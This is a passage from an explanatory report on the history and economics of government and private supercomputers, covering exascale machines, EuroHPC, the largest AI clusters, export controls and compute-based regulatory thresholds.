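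| Main chips in each node | 1 AMD processor, 4 AMD GPUs | 2 Intel processors, 6 Intel GPUs | 4 AMD combined processors |
| Rmax (exaFLOP/s) | 1.353 | 1.012 | 1.809 |
| GigaFLOP/s per watt | 55 | 26 | 61 |
| First planned delivery | 2021 | 2018 | late 2022 |
| First exascale result | May 2022 | May 2024 | November 2024 |

Frontier came closest to its plan. Oak Ridge received the hardware in 2021 and opened the full system to the project's teams in April 2023. El Capitan was about a year late but faster than first planned. In 2019, Livermore promised a peak of 1.5 exaFLOP/s, and the finished machine has a peak of 2.8 exaFLOP/s.

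### Aurora's redesign

Aurora was the programme's main procurement failure. The Energy Department ordered it in April 2015 as a 180-petaFLOP/s machine, to be delivered in 2018 for about $200 million. It was to use Knights Hill, the next chip in the Xeon Phi series that had powered Tianhe-2. Intel had trouble with its new manufacturing process and cancelled the chip in 2017. The department then changed the order to an exascale machine for 2021, and later signed a contract for it worth more than $500 million.

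Intel now had to supply a large GPU for scientific computing, something it had never sold before. The chip, Ponte Vecchio, has more than 100 billion transistors on many pieces of silicon made by several processes. In 2020 Intel announced that another of its manufacturing processes was late, and it moved some production to TSMC in Taiwan. Workers finished installing Aurora in June 2023. Argonne opened it to scientists in general on 27 January 2025, more than six years after the original delivery date.

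Aurora's performance was also disappointing. It passed one exaFLOP/s with 9,234 of its 10,624 nodes, at less than half of Frontier's energy efficiency. In May 2024 Diachin reported that staff were still working on problems with the network, the storage system and some of the hardware. Aurora also ranked low on HPCG, but Allen and colleagues note that this run used only 4,096 nodes. At the same rate per node, the whole machine would have scored about 14.6 petaFLOP/s, slightly more than Frontier.

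In 2021 Intel announced a charge of about $300 million in its federal business, which analysts took to be a penalty for Aurora's delay. The delay hurt scientists more, because only a few of the project's teams could measure their programs' performance on Aurora before their funding ended. Intel has since stopped selling Ponte Vecchio without producing a direct successor, so the work teams did specifically for that chip has limited future use.

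The department had reduced its risk by ordering from different chip makers. If all three laboratories had chosen Intel, the United States would have had no exascale machine in 2022. But the 2015 contract committed Argonne to a chip that did not yet exist, to be made by a process that Intel had not yet mastered. The NSA had turned down IBM's first Stretch computer 60 years earlier partly because its memory was unproven.

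### El Capitan's combined processor

El Capitan's chip, AMD's MI300A, puts 24 ordinary processor cores and a GPU in one package, where they share 128 gigabytes of fast memory. The cores and the GPU can therefore work on the same copy of an array, whereas a program on Frontier often has to copy the array from the processor's memory to the GPU's before the GPU can work on it efficiently.

This makes old programs much easier to convert. A team can move one loop to the GPU and leave the next on the ordinary cores without copying data between them. That suits Livermore, whose weapons codes are large and have taken decades to write. The chip's disadvantage is its fixed amount of memory. Each Frontier node has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and another 512 on its GPUs, whereas each El Capitan node has only the 512 gigabytes on its four chips.

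Scientists used El Capitan for unclassified research for a short time before Livermore moved it to secret work on nuclear weapons in 2025.

### EuroHPC and JUPITER

No single European country had built a machine on this scale. In March 2017 seven countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, agreed to buy supercomputers together. In 2018 the European Union set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking to run the programme, with an initial budget of about €1 billion. For the largest machines, the EU typically pays up to half the price. The host country, sometimes with partners, pays the rest, and the two sides divide the computing time in proportion to what they paid. EuroHPC's first large systems included LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

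JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, was EuroHPC's first exascale machine. It costs about €500 million, including six years of operation. The EU pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. The French company Eviden and the German company ParTec won the contract in 2023, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz opened the machine in September 2025.

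EuroHPC also hoped to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign chips, but JUPITER has done little to achieve this so far. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) describes JUPITER's main section as an Eviden design with Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which connect a processor and a GPU with a fast link. Jülich also ordered a smaller section with a European processor, SiPearl's Rhea, but the chip was years late. Waiting for newer American chips did improve JUPITER's energy efficiency. It achieves 63 gigaFLOP/s per watt on HPL, slightly more than El Capitan.

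### Whether the machines were worth buying

Critics argue that few scientists need an exascale computer. Aurora began its first year with 34 projects from the Energy Department's main competition for computing time and 13 from a second scheme. To qualify for the main competition, a program had to run on about a fifth of the machine, or 2,000 nodes. This threshold suggests that several smaller computers could have done much of the work. But at the speed of Aurora's HPL run, 2,000 nodes reach about 219 petaFLOP/s, more than all of Summit. Machines a fifth of Aurora's size would still have needed GPUs and the new software.

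Electricity is a smaller part of the cost than the 2008 study suggested it might be. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running Frontier at its HPL power for a year would cost about $22 million, and Aurora about $34 million. Over six years, power would cost roughly a fifth of Frontier's purchase price and two-fifths of Aurora's.

Kothe's criticisms of the project carry weight because he ran it for most of its life and otherwise praises it. He estimates that unnecessary management rules added about 10 percent to its cost and duration, and says that preparations occupied its leaders for two or three months before each major review. He also notes that the project spent less than 5 percent of its budget on AI, even as AI became far more important, and that it ended without a formal next phase, which left smaller successors to maintain its software.

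The most serious criticism is that chip makers now design for AI. Dongarra and colleagues show that Nvidia's B200 multiplies matrices in double precision more slowly than its predecessor, the H200. This matters less for many simulations, because the B200's memory is two-thirds faster and its double-precision speed outside matrix multiplication rose from 33.5 to 40 teraFLOP/s. Programs limited by memory speed should therefore run faster on the B200.

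Dongarra and his colleagues, four of whom work for Nvidia, also propose a remedy. A program can split each 64-bit number into several 8-bit pieces, multiply the pieces on the fast circuits meant for AI, and add up the results. In early tests on a B200, this raised the speed of HPL from 34.5 to 68.4 teraFLOP/s and improved its energy efficiency by 70 percent.

The method suits matrix multiplication, which dominates HPL but only some scientific programs. The others still need ordinary double-precision circuits. On the B300, a later version of the B200 that Nvidia designed for AI, those circuits reach only about 1.2 teraFLOP/s. AMD kept double precision fast in the chips it made for Frontier and El Capitan, after the Energy Department had paid for some of the research. Kothe calls the failure to continue PathForward a missed opportunity and thinks such investment is needed "now more than ever".

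## Governments and the largest AI clusters

In 2019 the computer best equipped to train AI models was Summit at Oak Ridge, which had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs that the Energy Department had bought for science. By March 2025 it was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had installed 200,000 GPUs in a former Electrolux building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) traces this shift from government to private ownership across about 500 systems.

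### From public to private owners

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on one campus that, when it starts operating, has at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system. This threshold rises with the technology, so it does not go out of date as the MTOPS limits did. Pilz and colleagues found systems through company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs and a database of well-known AI models, and calculated each system's peak speed from the number and type of its chips. They classed a system as public if a government or university owned it, private if a company did, and mixed if it was jointly owned or was a private project that got over a quarter of its money from a government.

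Companies' share of the total 16-bit speed rose from just under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Governments kept buying systems, but the speed of their leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company systems.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think they may have underestimated the shift toward private ownership, because companies publish less about their machines than governments do. Most of the missing systems are probably private, so the 2025 figure for companies' share is unlikely to be too high. The 2019 figure is less certain. If companies were already leaving large systems undisclosed then, their share started above 40 percent and rose by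 less than the dataset shows.

Later estimates are based on chip sales, so they rely less on owners' announcements. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Governments outside the United States supported projects that accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of those projects too.

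The table shows the five largest known sites in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
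| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. By the same measure, El Capitan, the fastest American government machine, is equivalent to about 45,000 H100s. The comparison slightly favours the companies, because buildings at one site can be several kilometres apart and do not always share a network. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that a company has held it throughout.

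### El Capitan and Colossus

A fair comparison has to use one precision at a time, 16-bit for AI or 64-bit for simulation.

| | El Capitan | Colossus, March 2025 | Colossus 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 44 | 200 | about 1,460 |
| 64-bit speed on HPL (exaFLOP/s) | 1.8 | about 8, if it ran the test | about 4, if it ran the test |
| Cost | $0.6 billion | $7 billion | $36 billion by August |
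| Power (megawatts) | 30 | 300 | 1,246 |

El Capitan had 22 percent of Colossus's 16-bit speed in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, and it has about 3 percent of Colossus 2's. The 64-bit figures for Colossus and Colossus 2 are rough estimates because xAI never submitted an HPL result. If each of the 200,000 chips in Colossus ran as fast as those in Microsoft's Eagle, Colossus would reach 7.8 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits, over four times El Capitan's score.

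Colossus 2 would do worse than its predecessor at double precision. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had about 110,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and 330,000 B300s by the summer of 2026. The B300 is very slow at double precision, so nearly all of the speed would come from the B200s, at about 34.5 teraFLOP/s each. Even with the number-splitting method described earlier, which helps only some programs, a weapons laboratory could not simply rent the newest AI cluster in place of its own machine.

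The Energy Department paid about $14 million for each exaFLOP/s of El Capitan's 16-bit peak speed, and xAI paid about $35 million for Colossus. Pilz and colleagues suggest that public buyers often get larger discounts. The department had also agreed on its price years before the rush for AI chips, and had separately paid for some of AMD's research. The cost of Colossus is an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three. The power figures exaggerate the gap between the two systems because El Capitan's is its average draw during the HPL benchmark, while Colossus's is the most the whole site might need, including cooling.

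Companies also build much faster than governments. Livermore announced El Capitan in 2019 and first ran it at full speed in 2024. Construction of Colossus began in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that 100,000 chips were running there by early September.

Anthropic has rented all of the original Colossus from SpaceXAI since May 2026. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites, under a contract that runs to 2029. Two weeks of that rent is about the full price of El Capitan. The Pentagon also rents computing power from the company.

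### What the American government buys

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to research at the Energy Department's laboratories. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) calls it an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". The plan is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, their experimental data and AI models from private companies. By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts the programme at $5 billion, about a seventh of what Colossus 2 had cost by August. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has had to deny reports that his office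 takes its money from other research.

When the US Department of Energy bought Frontier and El Capitan, it paid for the whole machine and decided who used it. It is getting some of its newer machines on different terms. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two computers at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. An official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would house them, and both sides would share the computing time. The announcement described the $1 billion as a mix of public and private money but did not give the split.

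Lux was meant to start in early 2026. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that it opened in November for work ranging from nuclear fusion to weather prediction. It entered the TOP500 in 14th place, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The machine in 12th place scored 343 petaFLOP/s, so Lux has less than a fifth of El Capitan's speed on HPL, although its chips are better at AI than that suggests. Discovery, Frontier's successor, is due in 2028.

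The department made a similar arrangement with Nvidia and Oracle for Argonne. Solstice, the larger of the two main machines, is to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. That would give it about five times El Capitan's 16-bit speed, but about a sixth of what Colossus 2 already has.

The government still buys its own computers for secret weapons work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, has ordered two, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos. NNSA (2026) says HPE will build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

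The partnerships give the laboratories AI computers sooner and with less public money. But the companies keep some of the computing time, so scientists may get less of it than the size of the machine suggests. The scientists also get hardware designed for other customers. The value of the arrangement depends on how the partners divide time and costs, which the department should publish if it wants outsiders to judge.

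### Europe's AI factories

In 2024 the European Union allowed EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, to set up "AI factories". These are supercomputing centres with machines suited to AI and staff who help companies and researchers use them. EuroHPC had chosen 19 by October 2025. Most build on existing centres, including the one in Jülich that runs JUPITER. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time, so the factories subsidise firms that could not afford a large cluster.

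The EU also plans up to five much larger "gigafactories", with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors would own them and supply most of the money. The Commission proposed that the EU pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computers and that the host countries at least match that.

| Machines | Who pays | Who owns or supplies them | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and Vision | US government | US government | weapons scientists on Mission, unclassified research on Vision |
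| Lux, Discovery, Solstice | US government and companies | companies supply them and the laboratories house them | the laboratories' researchers and the companies |
| EU AI factories | EU up to half, host countries the rest | mostly EuroHPC | researchers, public bodies, start-ups and other firms |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | mostly private investors | companies | paying customers, with some time for public users |

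Colossus passed 100,000 chips in September 2024, so the gigafactories will be years behind the largest American sites when they open, even with newer chips. They will not make Europe a rival to the companies in the table of the largest sites. They could still be useful to a European company that wants to adapt an existing model, or to a hospital that cannot send its data abroad, since neither needs the largest cluster.

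### The threshold of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired or owned a large AI cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order covered machines in a single data centre, connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The order did not specify how many bits the numbers should have, and chips that support 8-bit arithmetic usually run it at twice the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. The table gives peak speeds as multiples of the threshold.

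| Cluster | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Colossus with 100,000 chips, September 2024 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| Colossus with 200,000 chips, February 2025 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 15 | about 29 |

El Capitan's peak speed is below the threshold at both 16 and 8 bits. Chip makers also advertise a higher speed for matrices in which half of the numbers are zero, and by that measure El Capitan's 8-bit peak would be 1.8 times the threshold. Colossus exceeded the threshold at 8 bits from September 2024, but was slightly below it at 16 bits until the company added more chips. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but never completed them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

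The threshold, equal to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, would soon have become outdated. In early 2025 at most one or two known clusters were that large. By late 2026 more than 20 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks had reached that size, provided that the chips at each site work as one network. Officials could easily have handled 20 reports. The larger problem was that the order set the threshold by speed alone, so it needed to define speed precisely, as the long MTOPS formula had tried to do.

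Outsiders can count clusters even without a rule that requires owners to report them. Epoch AI does this using satellite photographs, building permits and company statements. It estimates how much power the computers use from the heat their cooling units can remove, which it judges by the size and number of units on the roof. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

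Photographs show much less about the chips inside. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, although its power estimate hardly changed. Its *AI data centers updates* attributes the cut to a different view of which chips were there. Epoch AI also does not name the owner or user of the chips at a large site in Johor, Malaysia. A reporting rule could establish which chips a site holds and who owns and uses them, at least where owners obey it.

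### Limits on chips

American export rules restrict both whole supercomputers and single AI chips. A chip's score is its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, and the main limit is 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000. A chip gets similar scores at 8-bit and 16-bit lengths, so this formula avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 reporting order.

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to go further with its AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world into three groups of countries, much as the 1996 rules had divided it into four. Close allies could buy freely, countries such as China could buy almost nothing, and most others could buy up to about 50,000 H100s each over three years without special permission. Nvidia objected that the framework would control technology already found in gaming computers, an argument similar to Apple's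 in 1999. The comparison was weak because the caps applied to thousands of data-centre chips. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department also relaxed its policy towards China and began to consider, case by case, applications to export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It has been stricter about remote access, and the November 2026 rule described earlier bars Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

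These controls seem to have kept Chinese clusters small. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the three largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 before its latest expansion. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are slower and less efficient, which Cottier and Bye blame on export controls.

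The site in Inner Mongolia still has about seven times the 16-bit speed of LineShine, the supercomputer that leads the TOP500. China has got around the controls more successfully for simulation, which needs only one machine with tens of thousands of slower processors, than for AI, where its companies compete with clusters of a million processors.

### Why less computing may be enough

Other rules set thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model rather than by the speed of a cluster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, uses 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

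Their forecast points to a familiar weakness of fixed limits, which more and more ordinary products exceed as chips become cheaper. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many had used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Outsiders had generally guessed that the models took more computation to train.

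*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most recent gains in capability to better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would then be matched in 2028 by one that takes 0.5 × 10^26, which would fall below California's threshold. Officials had to raise the MTOPS limits as computers improved. If they considered only hardware, they would raise training thresholds too, when those thresholds may need to fall as algorithms improve.

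Progress in training methods is hard to stop by limiting access to computers. Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements in the training methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that half of them could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who in November had proposed that AI companies set themselves common limits on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss usually means a better model. Its advantage over counting operations is that it also reflects better algorithms. But it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that companies do next, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what worked. In Kaplan's main example, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), three OpenAI models, GPT-4o,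 o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it while allowing the stronger o3.

Kaplan proposes measuring what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. His company would be subject to such limits and has an interest in their form, but the disclosure about training does not depend on accepting his proposal.

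Large clusters are still important. At the 40 percent of peak speed that Pilz and colleagues assume, the 2025 version of Colossus would take about two weeks to perform 10^26 operations, Colossus 2 about two days, and El Capitan a little over two months. A company that rents 325,000 GPUs for years must therefore use most of them for experiments and for answering customers. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The size of a company's clusters may thus indicate how fast it can improve its models, even when the size of its last training run indicates little about their capabilities.

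### Arguments over the precedent

The American government often compares its AI programmes with the early history of the weapons laboratories. Trump's order on the Genesis Mission likened it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos. The same laboratories run the mission, so the analogy fits its organisation, but it doesn't fit the market. The Manhattan Project had no private competitors, and when Livermore ordered LARC and Los Alamos ordered Stretch in the 1950s, few other customers wanted machines that fast.

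Supercomputing specialists disagree about whether the government can still influence what manufacturers build. Kothe, the former director of the Exascale Computing Project, wants it to fund chip makers' research again. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra argued in 2022 that cloud companies had become the customers who mattered, and that laboratories would have to adapt to hardware designed for others. Purchases since then mostly support their view. The three American exascale machines together cost about what Anthropic now pays every six weeks for its share of Colossus, so the government cannot be the anchor customer for AI chips. It may still be one for chips that compute in double precision, which weapons laboratories need but AI companies do not.

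Both sides of the debate over compute governance, the policy of regulating AI through its hardware, can cite the history of export controls. Supporters can argue that the old limits failed largely because anyone could assemble a cluster from parts on open sale. AI chips are easier to track. A few companies design the best ones, TSMC makes most of them, and a cluster on the scale of Colossus needs far more than a dealer could quietly resell. Opponents can answer that the limits of the 1990s were out of date within a year or two, and that officials kept raising them without good evidence of the danger. Barnett's findings also support the opponents' argument that a laboratory that cannot buy more chips can still learn to do more with the ones it has, an argument with no close equivalent in the 1990s.
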